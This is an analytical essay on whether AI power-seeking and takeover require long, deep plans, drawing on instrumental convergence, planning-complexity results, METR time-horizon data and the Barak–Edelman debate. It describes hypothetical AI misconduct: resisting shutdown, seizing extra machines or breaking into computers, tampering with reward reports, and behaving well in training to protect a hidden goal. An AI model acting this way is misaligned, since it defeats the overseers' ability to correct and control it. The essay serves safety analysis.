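# Whether Power-Seeking Requires Long, Elaborate Plans

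## Power-seeking, planning and agents with limited computation

Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep the ability to achieve many different ends, for example through money, computing power, access to systems or influence over people. A worry in AI safety is that AI agents, programs that pursue goals by taking actions on their own, might seek power whatever goals people give them, because power helps with nearly any goal. Some agents might gain so much power that people could no longer correct or stop them. People often doubt this because seizing control of a country seems to require a long, intricate plan, which an agent with limited computation may never find.

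The term "power-seeking" covers both elaborate plans and simple steps, as two imaginary agents show. One sets out to take over a country. Before it acts, it has to work out which officers will obey which orders, who controls the banks and broadcasters, what neighbouring states will do, and in what order to move. Most of these steps gain it nothing unless the later ones succeed. The other agent is converting a large archive of files. It finds an idle second machine and starts using it to finish sooner. It needs to know only that two machines are faster than one, and it benefits within hours. Because a spare machine is useful for almost any task, this agent has also gained a little power.

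Even a small grab for power takes time before it helps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of an agent with ten minutes left to finish a coding task. Breaking into extra computers would help in principle, but the agent might not have time to do it.

### Instrumental convergence

The worry about power-seeking rests on the thesis of instrumental convergence. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The thesis holds that some means, such as resources and survival, help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals will pursue them.

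In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These included drives to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot can't win games while it is unplugged, so it has a reason to keep people from unplugging it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble following this argument and explaining it to friends.

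The argument for acquiring resources is hardly longer. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. Omohundro (2013) argued in *Rational agents have universal drives* that its harmless-looking goal therefore gives it a motive to break into computers and rob banks. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), gives a milder example in which a system that aims to prove theorems could spend money on research assistants, or on computers to search for proofs.

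In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a general thesis. Certain intermediate aims would raise an agent's chances of reaching its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discussed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He thought "drive" was an unhelpful word because it suggests an inner tug. For example, filling out a tax return is a fairly convergent goal for people in modern societies, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. They do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

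The philosopher Christian Tarsney notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that neither Omohundro nor Bostrom used the word "power" much, and he suggests that many if not all of the usual candidates for instrumental goals fall under it. He informally defines power as the ability to influence outcomes in the world, and also gives a formal definition. An agent loses all its power if it is destroyed, and money, energy and computing resources give it more, whatever its goals.

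### Why the thesis began with very capable agents

Both men were thinking of very capable agents, for reasons related to planning. Bostrom's main reason was that an agent must recognise an instrumental reason before it can act on it, and a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise it. He therefore wrote mostly about superintelligent agents, which are far better than any human at reasoning from ends to means.

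Bostrom also argued that, with mature technology, such an agent could gather resources from a large part of the observable universe by launching a single self-copying space probe. Almost any use for the resources would justify so little effort. Even an agent whose whole goal was to make 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to recount them, provided that doing so had no relevant downside and no other action promised more. He allowed that agents without such easy ways to acquire resources may often find the investment not worthwhile, and that the same may hold for agents with rivals of similar strength. Tarsney's formal analysis reaches a similar conclusion: the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a crowded world, where pursuing power is very risky.

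In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on his paper, Omohundro (2009) reasoned that a system able to rewrite itself would improve itself by finding inconsistencies in its choices that could waste its resources. It would remove them when the repair did not take too many resources. In the limit, it would always choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

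No real system reaches that limit. In *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, Omohundro (2013) considers an agent that can receive S different observations and take A different actions at each of N steps. Finding the best action by straightforward calculation takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N computational steps. With ten possible observations and ten possible actions, that comes to about 5 × 10^10 for a task of five steps and 10^21 for a task of ten, so real systems have to approximate. Omohundro still expected sufficiently powerful systems to show the drives. He wrote that weaker systems might at first be unable to act fully on their motivations, but that they would be driven to add resources and improve themselves until they could.

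A wide range of agents could see that more computing power would help them, which takes one inference, but could not come close to working out how to take control of a country. The dispute about long plans is mostly about these agents.

### What a bounded agent has to work out

A bounded agent has limited computation, memory, time and information, so it cannot work out the best possible course of action. People are bounded agents, and so is any computer program that acts in the world. Researchers study how such agents should reason. The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths, speaking on the website Edge, calls his approach resource rationality and relates it to bounded optimality, an idea Stuart Russell proposed in AI research.

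A small decision tree shows what an agent has to compute. Suppose a job takes six hours on one machine and three hours on two. The agent can start at once, or it can first spend half an hour asking for a second machine, with an 80% chance of getting it.

```
CHOICE
 |-- start at once ........................ 6.0 hours
 |-- ask for a second machine (0.5 hours)
      CHANCE
       |-- granted (80%): 0.5 + 3 ......... 3.5 hours
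       |-- refused (20%): 0.5 + 6 ......... 6.5 hours
```

If the agent asks, the job takes an average of 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 6.5 = 4.1 hours, compared with six if it doesn't. To work this out, the agent has to look beyond the request to the answer and then to the finished job. An agent's planning horizon is the number of steps ahead for which it works out the consequences of its actions. With a horizon of one step, the agent in the example sees only that asking takes half an hour and gets no work done, so it starts the job without asking.

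The agent could also choose well without looking so far ahead. Suppose it has learned from earlier jobs that a second machine usually saves about three hours. It can then score the position "has two machines" directly instead of searching the rest of the branch. A rough score used in place of further search is called a value estimate.

The branching factor is the number of actions open to the agent at each step. In the example it is two, and there is only one choice. If an agent has ten actions at every step, there are a hundred possible two-step sequences and ten billion ten-step sequences. A full plan is a complete sequence of steps, or responses to events, that the agent works out before acting. A full plan for taking over a country would presumably have many more than ten steps.

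An agent with a second machine is still easy to stop, because someone can take the machine back. Decisive power is enough power that no one else can stop or reverse what its holder does. Bostrom later called something close to this a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning advantages large enough for complete world domination, and Carlsmith adopts the term. A takeover plan is a plan that an agent chooses because it expects the plan to lead to decisive power. A company that buys one machine after another because each purchase pays for itself therefore has no takeover plan, even if it ends up owning most of the machines in the world.

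### Three questions inside one

"Does power-seeking require long plans?" runs together three questions, and people who disagree about the answer are often answering different ones.

Whether an agent can find a takeover plan depends on how many steps the plan has, how many actions are available at each step, and what shortcuts the agent has for searching through them. An agent can know that the result would be useful without being able to find a plan, just as most people know what they would do with a billion dollars but very few have a workable plan for getting it.

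An agent can gain some power without a takeover plan, as the archive agent did. It may not need to understand why more resources help, either. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on an online reference site, describes how a system could form the habit of seeking resources without that understanding. Programmers give the system more computing power, it does better at its goals, and reinforcement then strengthens whatever behaviour goes with having more. The example of the spare machine doesn't show that an agent could get from gains like these to decisive power.

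Finally, an agent that found a takeover plan might not choose it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from the claim that something would help agents reach their goals to the claim that they will pursue it. The argument for catastrophe also requires that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of other people. A plan must also be better than its alternatives. In Arbital's example, a $20,000 plane ticket will get a traveller to San Francisco, but so will a $400 one. Carlsmith has set out in detail the conditions under which seizing power would be the rational choice for an AI, including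 how good its best alternative is.

An observer who sees no takeover attempt cannot easily tell whether the agent would reject the option if it considered it. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) gives the example of a person asked to fetch coffee, who probably never thinks of taking over the world to make sure of getting it. The idea may never come up because the person would reject it at once, so it isn't worth thinking about. Carlsmith compares this person with a sociopath who feels no guilt but has never considered robbing an elderly neighbour, though the robbery would be profitable by the sociopath's own standards. Neither does any harm, but a wider search over possible plans would change only the sociopath's behaviour.

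These questions have led to four positions. Some hold that plans for decisive power have so many steps, and so many alternatives at each step, that an agent with limited computation would rarely find one that works. Others attribute the limit to the world as much as to the agent, because beyond some horizon events are so hard to predict that further foresight stops helping, even for a much better planner. A third view, opposed to both, is that power usually grows through small acts that bring immediate benefits, with no overall plan behind them. The fourth position, rational restraint, is that an agent short of time and attention would find a risky power grab not worth the trouble, even if it had a plan for one.

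## The argument that plans for decisive power are too deep to find

One reason to doubt that AI agents will seize power is that they would have trouble finding a plan that works. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent can reach decisive power only through many steps that depend on one another, so most of them achieve little unless the rest succeed.
2. The number of candidate plans grows exponentially with the number of steps.
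3. An agent with limited computation can examine only a tiny share of the candidates.
4. Therefore, such an agent will rarely find a plan that leads to decisive power.

Suppose a takeover needs 30 steps and the agent has ten options at each one. That makes 10^30 possible sequences. A computer that checks a billion sequences a second gets through about 3 × 10^16 of them in a year. If it picks sequences at random, about 3 × 10^13 of them would have to succeed for it to expect to find one success in that year. If exactly one succeeds, the search would take more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

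Faster computers hardly help. Each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by ten, so a machine a thousand times as fast can search only three steps further. In a year, the machine that checks a billion sequences a second can check every sequence of 16 steps, and one a million times as fast can check every sequence of 22.

The example also understates the agent's difficulty, because it assumes that each check takes a billionth of a second and always gives the right answer. Nobody has a simulator that can predict whether a particular general would join a coup, and some events may be unpredictable however long the agent thinks.

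### What planning theory proves

Two results from computer science support the claim about exponential growth. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) analysed a very simple model of planning. The world consists of conditions that are either true or false. An action has preconditions, which must be true for it to have any effect, and postconditions, the changes it makes. In a model of a coup, the action "broadcast a decree" might require that the plotters control the radio station and that the transmitter has power. It would make "the provinces have heard the decree" true and "the plot is secret" false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal.

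Bylander showed that just telling whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even if every action, like the broadcast, has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. This means the problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, and all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. The shortest plan may also be exponentially long. The result applies to every kind of planner, including hierarchical, reactive and opportunistic ones, so an agent can't escape the worst case by planning in stages or by improvising.

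The difficulty depends more on how the steps interfere with one another than on how many there are. If actions only ever make conditions true, and no action needs a condition to be false, a planner can solve the problem quickly. It takes every available action until nothing new becomes possible, then checks whether it has reached the goal. Problems become hard when one action can undo conditions that another needs. A coup probably has many such steps, since arresting one general may put the others on their guard.

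A worst-case theorem also doesn't show how common the hard problems are. Rintanen (2004) reports that Bylander's later work found most solvable problems to be easy for naive hill-climbing, a method that keeps taking steps that look like improvements. The hard problems lie near the boundary between problems that mostly have solutions and problems that mostly don't. It isn't clear which side of that boundary seizing a country falls on. People also face the same worst case as machines, so the theorem cannot show that takeover plans are beyond AI agents in particular.

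Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, studied planning when actions have uncertain results. Their planner uses a simulator that takes any situation and action and returns one randomly drawn outcome and the reward. The planner tries each of k actions C times from its current situation, then does the same from every resulting situation, to a depth of H steps. It then works backwards, averaging over the outcomes of each action and keeping the best action at each point, until it has a score for each action it could take now.

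The search takes computation on the order of (kC)^H, where k is the number of actions, C is the number of samples of each, and H is the number of steps ahead. Depth is the obstacle because H is in the exponent. With two actions and three samples of each, the tree has about 7,800 endpoints at five steps and 60 million at ten. A vast and complicated world is not an obstacle in itself, because the formula does not include the number of possible situations, and a small sample of what might happen next is enough to choose well.

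How deep the planner must look depends on how patient it is. If it values a reward 10% less for every step of delay, a reward 44 steps away is worth about 1% of an immediate one, and the planner loses little by ignoring anything later. If it values rewards only 1% less per step, it has to look about 460 steps ahead to reach that point. An agent with long-term aims has more reason to plan deeply, but its search also takes far more computation.

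Kearns and colleagues also proved that a planner with only a simulator cannot always avoid this exponential growth in computation. Their proof uses a tree in which every step is a choice between two branches and only one randomly chosen endpoint gives a reward. Until the planner reaches that endpoint, it gets no information about where to look, so it needs on the order of 2^H simulator calls for a tree of H steps, or about a billion for 30 steps.

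### How many plans succeed, and how good the guidance is

That tree has a single winning path and no clues along the way. With more winning paths, or with clues, a deep plan could be easy to find. The table keeps the 30 steps, the ten options at each step and the billion checks a second, but varies how many of the ten options work at each step.

| Options that work at each step | Sequences that succeed | Average time for a blind search to find one |
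|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 1 | 3 × 10^13 years |
| 2 of 10 | 1 billion | 30,000 years |
| 3 of 10 | 2 × 10^14 | 8 weeks |
| 5 of 10 | 9 × 10^20 | 1 second |

Even in the last row, only about one sequence in a billion succeeds. The argument from depth therefore also has to assume that successful plans are extremely rare among the candidates, which may be true of long plans but doesn't follow from their length alone.

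How rare successful plans are depends partly on how capable the agent is. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith points out that the classic argument for AI takeover relies heavily on AIs that could take over very easily and in many different ways. Many sequences of actions would succeed for such an AI, but far fewer would for a weaker agent that could take over only by specific routes. The depth argument is therefore much stronger for agents of modest ability than for the superintelligent ones Bostrom had in mind.

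Guidance can make an even bigger difference. If the agent could tell after each step whether it was still on a path to success, it would need at most 300 checks, ten for each of 30 steps. More realistically, it might have a value estimate that reliably cuts the ten options at each step to the best two. That leaves about a billion sequences, which the computer in the example checks in a second. Kearns and colleagues note that their planner can use value estimates similarly, by scoring the situations at the bottom of its tree instead of counting them as zero.

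A planner can also save work by recognising when different sequences lead to the same situation. If the order of the steps doesn't matter, only how often the agent has taken each option, the 10^30 sequences pass through fewer than 850 million distinct situations, which a computer could look through in under a second. Real plans seldom allow so much merging, because the order of events often matters. But the argument counts sequences, which can overstate the size of the search by many orders of magnitude.

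An AI agent that has learned from the many written accounts of how people took power would also start with some candidate plans. It would still have to adapt them to its own situation, which no general or party leader has been in. The agent might break the goal into subgoals and plan for each separately, which could shrink the search further if the subgoals don't interfere with one another.

Someone who accepts the argument from depth can reply that real guidance is unreliable. An agent that judged its progress by how many computers it controlled would favour steps that people notice and reverse. Small errors also compound. Suppose only one plan works, and at each of 30 steps the value estimate has a one in ten chance of wrongly discarding the option that plan needs. The plan then survives the search only 4% of the time. The reply is weaker if many plans work, because the agent can discard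 most of them and still have one left.

### Carrying out a plan

The same arithmetic applies after an agent has found a plan. If each of 30 steps works 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, the whole plan works 4% of the time. At 99% per step, it works 74% of the time. An agent can raise its chance of success from 4% to 74% with one independent retry per step, because both attempts at a step fail only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

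Retries work much less well if some failures are permanent. If an officer reports the plotters to the police, they don't get a second chance. If half of the failures at each step are permanent, allowing one retry per step raises the chance of success from 4% to only about 20%. A programmer whose code crashes can usually fix it and run it again. A takeover probably has more steps where failure can be permanent than ordinary work does, because other people are trying to prevent it.

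*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same arithmetic to show how small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing t steps is p^t, so it can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. With a target of 50%, a model that is right 90% of the time manages six or seven steps. At 99% it manages 69, and at 99.9% nearly 700. The last improvement is less than one percentage point and would barely show on a test of single steps.

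They then measured how well language models carry out a plan they are given. The models received a list that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers between -99 and 99. On each turn, they had to look up the number for a given word and add it to a running total. They had the plan and all the information they needed, and nearly all of them got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones.

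The models also became less accurate as they went along. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a mix of right and wrong ones. The more errors a model saw in its record, the more it went on to make, and larger models had this problem too. Performance over many steps is therefore worse than the formula suggests, because the formula treats each step as equally reliable. However, Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier answer in their record was wrong.

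Written reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than six additions. When models could reason in writing, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy or better, Claude-4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These models are from 2025, and current ones are much more capable.

Adding up numbers is very different from running a conspiracy, because there is only one correct next step and nobody is trying to stop the model from taking it. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world. But their results make it hard to argue that accumulating errors prevent AI agents from carrying out long plans, because small gains in reliability can greatly increase the length of the plans they can complete.

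### Whether the agent considers a takeover plan at all

An agent can't choose a plan it never considers. Carlsmith's framework makes considering a takeover plan a separate condition for an AI to seek takeover, and he calls this condition "takeover-inclusive search". The AI has to know enough about the world to recognise paths to takeover and see what it would gain from them, and its search has to include at least one such plan.

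An agent might not pursue a plan for power because it would reject the plan or because it never finds it. Carlsmith's coffee-fetcher would reject a takeover even if it thought of one, while his sociopath overlooks a robbery that would be profitable. If plans for decisive power are too deep to find, agents fail to pursue them for the same reason as the sociopath, and this protection lasts only as long as their search stays poor.

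Considering a takeover is also much easier than finding a way to do it. "Take control of the data centre" is a single thought, and an agent could have it within seconds of starting a task. The exponential search arises in working out how to get past the guards, the staff and the access controls. An agent may therefore consider taking over, find no workable route and carry on with its job. It might look again later, when it has more resources or knows more.

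Carlsmith expects smarter-than-human planners to meet the condition by default, because they will understand the paths to takeover and search widely enough to consider them. He adds that developers might be able to remove takeover plans at this stage if they learn to edit or filter the plans an AI considers. He also requires "adequate execution coherence", meaning that the AI must not later drop or undermine the plan because its priorities have changed, as people often do after resolving to go to the gym every day.

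### Task length and planning depth

If limited planning depth keeps AI agents from finding takeover plans, it matters how quickly that depth is increasing. The most widely used measure of progress on long tasks comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to complete the tasks at which the model has a 50% success rate.

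The time horizons of the best models have grown exponentially. METR (2026) put the average doubling time from 2019 to 2025 at about seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a faster rate for METR's chart, a doubling every four months. At that rate, the tasks that models can complete become about a thousand times as long in 40 months, compared with nearly six years at the slower rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models are still improving quickly and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

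The exact figures are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for models than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

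AI systems may also perform much worse at work than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's.

Even an accurate time horizon would not measure planning depth. A programmer may spend eight hours on a bug, repeatedly changing the code, running the program and reading the error message, but rarely has to think more than a few steps ahead. A chess player may spend ten minutes on a position and look fifteen moves deep. The bug would count as nearly 50 times as long as the chess problem on METR's measure.

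The way models complete long tasks widens the gap. They write out their reasoning, act, see what happens and adjust. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how well they do without a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Models such as GPT-5.5 reached 50% reliability only on questions that take people about three minutes, a horizon that has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. This suggests that models complete long tasks by working through them step by step, not by holding a full plan in mind from the start, although they can still work out a deep plan in writing.

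The tasks also differ from a takeover in how easily someone can check the result. As Newsroom America explains, reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, too. Judging whether a takeover plan would work seems closer to these last two tasks than to fixing code, and an agent that judges plans badly has poor guidance for its search.

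Still, the growth in time horizons is evidence against treating AI agents as blind searchers. In the example with ten options, a blind searcher's plans would grow by only one step for each tenfold increase in computation, whereas the length of tasks that models can complete has doubled every few months. Most of this growth must come from learned skill, good guesses about what to try next, and feedback along the way. It is much less certain that these would help as much with seizing power, because developers can let a model practise on thousands of programming tasks and score every attempt, but they can't give it comparable practice at takeovers.

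## The argument that foresight stops paying at long horizons

Enough computing power to check every possible sequence of steps wouldn't help an agent that can't predict what each step will lead to. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to be an advantage in making very long plans. They allowed that an AI might make such plans, but doubted that its plans would be much better than those of people with their own AI tools.

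They expected AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking and parts of science. They had doubts about what they called "three-dimensional chess", strategies so elaborate that people can't follow them. They presented their claims only as more likely true than false.

### Short-term and long-term goals

Barak and Edelman say that an agent has a goal if, in hindsight, pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation of what it did. They call a goal long-term if it needs planning on a scale similar to taking over the world, over long periods and with many other agents involved. Raising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, while choosing shares to maximise next week's return is a short-term one.

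Winning a chess game also counts as short-term, however many moves it takes. So does designing a bridge, because engineers can test whether a design is stable before anyone builds it. The distinction depends largely on whether someone can judge the work on its own merits. Nobody can judge a ten-year company strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. The line isn't always clear, though. One reader objected that science also depends on long programmes, such as Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, which looked uncertain until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

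According to Barak and Edelman, people would lose control to AI only if two hypotheses were both true:

1. There will be a powerful AI with long-term goals.
2. In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

They accept for the sake of argument that an AI could carry out strategies lasting years, and criticize the second hypothesis instead. An AI that tried to take over would face people equipped with very capable short-term AIs, so it would need a large advantage over the people and their AIs combined.

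Barak and Edelman also posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, where one reader doubted that the advantage had to be so large. If long-term goals made AIs only slightly more useful, equivalent to a 50% increase in computing power, nearly everyone might still choose to use such AIs, leaving people with fewer short-term AIs to rely on.

### When a rule of thumb does as well

Barak and Edelman's main analogy is weather forecasting. Technology has greatly improved forecasts, but they are still much less accurate the further ahead they are made. Complex computer models are most useful for forecasts of days to weeks. Beyond some point, they do no better than a simple rule such as predicting the usual weather for the time of year.

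A simple model shows how this could limit the value of intelligence. Suppose two forecasters predict a company's sales. The ordinary forecaster starts with an error of 1 unit and the better one with an error of 0.1, and both errors double every month. A rule of thumb, such as assuming average sales, has an error of 100 units at any horizon. Each forecaster switches to the rule of thumb when their own error would exceed 100.

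| Months ahead | Ordinary forecaster's error | Better forecaster's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.6 | 14.4 |
| 7 | 100 | 12.8 | 87.2 |
| 9 | 100 | 51.2 | 48.8 |
| 12 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The better forecaster has little advantage at one month, a very large one at seven months and none at twelve. Barak and Edelman cite related advice from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. He tells forecasters to skip questions that simple rules can answer and questions that nobody can answer, and to work on the ones in between.

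In the model, a forecast stops beating the rule of thumb after ln(B/e)/ln(g) months, where B is the rule's error, e is the forecaster's starting error and g is the factor by which the forecaster's error grows each month. That gives 6.6 months for the ordinary forecaster and 10 for the better one. Each tenfold cut in the starting error adds only 3.3 months, so a millionfold cut adds 20.

The result depends heavily on how fast errors grow. If they doubled every year instead of every month, a tenfold cut in the starting error would add more than three years of useful foresight, which might be long enough to matter in a struggle for power. Barak and Edelman give no growth rate for business or politics. Their argument shows how foresight could stop helping, but not whether that would happen before a takeover plan was complete.

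Some parts of the future may also be predictable much further ahead than others. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied on LessWrong that the essay misapplied chaos theory. In many chaotic systems, small measurement errors grow until the starting data no longer helps predict the outcome. Kosoy pointed out that this result assumes a system with bounded possible states, whereas economic output and technology have kept growing for a long time. An agent could plan around slow trends like these first and work back to nearer events.

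Barak answered that a simple rule captures the predictable part of such trends, and that the rest is noise in the long run. If so, everyone can see the trends and nobody gains much by being cleverer. Kosoy was suspicious of this claim and wanted a more rigorous argument for it. Even if everyone knows that demand for computing power will rise, a better planner might still have an advantage in working out how to profit from it.

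Weather forecasters can't change the weather, but an agent can make parts of its future more predictable by acting. A company worried that electricity prices will rise can sign a ten-year contract at a fixed price. It then no longer has to forecast the price, though it still has to consider whether the supplier will honour the contract.

### The AI chief executive and the AI adviser

Barak and Edelman compare two ways to use AI in running a company. In one, an AI adviser simulates the effects of decisions, makes suggestions and explains them in terms that people can check. For example, it might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. A human decides and evaluates the results.

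An AI chief executive would instead choose an entire long-term strategy. No single step would have to show measurable progress, and there would be no short explanation of why the strategy was good. The AI would be like a chess program that sacrifices its queen because it has found a good answer to every possible reply. The company would have to trust the AI and follow the strategy to the end to get any benefit.

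Barak and Edelman saw little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, and thought company boards would be unlikely to trust them. They couldn't rule out an AI with superhuman intuition about business, but found nothing in deep learning's successes up to 2022 to support the idea.

The two roles may be hard to keep apart. If the adviser's suggestions are nearly always better than the human's own ideas, the human has less and less reason to overrule them. Another LessWrong reader asked how easily a human with an AI adviser would turn into an AI with a human attached. The adviser could gain a great deal of influence this way without using any strategy too complex to explain.

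### What the scores of human leaders can show

Barak and Edelman also looked for evidence in the abilities of human leaders, using data from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues on Swedish men who had taken the army's entrance tests. They argued that if fast information processing were the key to leading companies or countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average. Leaders scored much lower, and often lower than people in lower-paid professions.

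| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, in thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
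| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

These averages can't show how much a leader would gain from far greater ability. Suppose success as a chief executive depends equally on ten independent traits, one of which is the ability the army tested. People whose total is three standard deviations above the mean would average only about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean on each trait (3/√10). That is close to the figure for the heads of large companies, even though ability matters as much as any other trait in this example. A candidate ten standard deviations above the mean in ability, and average in everything else, would have a higher total than that group.

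The example assumes that extra ability keeps helping at the same rate far beyond the human range. The Swedish data can't test this because nobody in the sample had such ability. The data are about as consistent with a benefit that stops growing early as with one that never stops growing.

Among the chief executives, scores rise with company size, which is some evidence that ability helps. American data suggest a stronger link. Marginal Revolution's *How smart are CEOs anyway?* (2015) reproduces the abstract of a study of 1,991 Fortune 500 chief executives. Between 37.5% and 41% of them had attended an elite school and so were probably in the top 1% of ability, and those with higher estimated ability ran companies with higher revenue. But attending an elite school is a rough measure of ability, since such schools also provide useful contacts.

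The alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the comparison with chief executives the essay's weakest point. He noted that executives also rely on long experience and that companies don't select them purely on performance. Edelman agreed that it might be, and said good evidence on intelligence and long-term strategy was very hard to find. He added that even if smarter executives did better, people might get the same benefit from short-term AIs.

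### Learning from distant rewards

The essay's argument about training concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and software strengthens those that lead to reward. Suppose the only reward comes after 100 steps, and each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end. The chances of avoiding a dead end multiply, as they do in carrying out a long plan, so only about one attempt in 38,000 reaches the reward. The system therefore has exponentially less to learn from as the horizon grows.

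This problem is much smaller in games. The rules allow few moves. A program such as AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, can also return to an earlier position and try another move, but a company can't rerun last year with a different strategy. Barak and Edelman therefore expected developers to train powerful AIs mostly on short-term objectives.

They also argued that such training would not reliably produce long-term goals unless those goals helped with the short-term objective. Their example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word. If it repeated "blah" enough times, the next "blah" would become easy to predict. A model that maximised its score over a whole text might make a few bad predictions at the start to get many easy ones later. GPT-3 didn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

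Some of these premises are out of date. In 2022, Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, and that other methods had produced the most exciting advances. Reinforcement learning has since led to gains in coding and mathematics. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) cites the solution of important open mathematical problems as one reason he changed his mind about what language models can do.

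The exponential formula still holds, but today's models have already learned from large amounts of text and code, so they make far fewer fatal mistakes than a model that tries actions at random. If the chance of a dead end is 0.1% per step instead of 10%, about 90% of attempts reach a reward 100 steps away. The long runs of correct additions that Sinha and colleagues recorded in 2025 show how rare errors can become.

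When a LessWrong reader asked Barak whether AIs in 2026 would be able to work autonomously for long periods, he predicted that such systems would consist of pieces that each make short-term progress people can interpret. In his example, a self-driving car would get from New York to Los Angeles by completing many short stretches, and its developers wouldn't train it by rewarding only arrival. Current agents do work through long tasks in small steps, as he expected, but training that rewards finished programs and correct proofs relies on end results more than he suggested.

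Progress on these tasks is weaker evidence about strategies that take years. By Barak and Edelman's definition, writing a program to a specification is a short-term goal, even if it takes an agent all day. Developers can't give a model much practice at ten-year strategies or takeovers.

Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* (2026) proposes a way to train models on questions with distant answers. If a question resolves in a year, the developers ask the model each month to predict what it will predict a month later, and reward it for being close. Only the last forecast is scored against the actual outcome. The early rewards could still favour forecasts that agree with one another but are wrong, so the method depends on the final score to correct them. If the event is unpredictable, the model would at best learn to give the same forecast as the rule of thumb.

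An AI could also acquire long-term goals that its developers never meant to train. Christiano described two ways this might happen. In the first, developers reward a coding AI for results, such as what users report in the first hour after release, and the AI learns to tamper with the reports. Developers discover this weeks later and train the AI not to do it, but it may learn only to avoid tampering that they would eventually discover. It would then have a reason to care about events weeks away.

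In the second mechanism, an AI that already has a long-term goal behaves well during training because it expects this to prevent training from changing the goal. Christiano guessed perhaps a 40% chance of serious problems from the first mechanism and 25% from the second. Neither mechanism requires the AI to be better than people at long-term planning.

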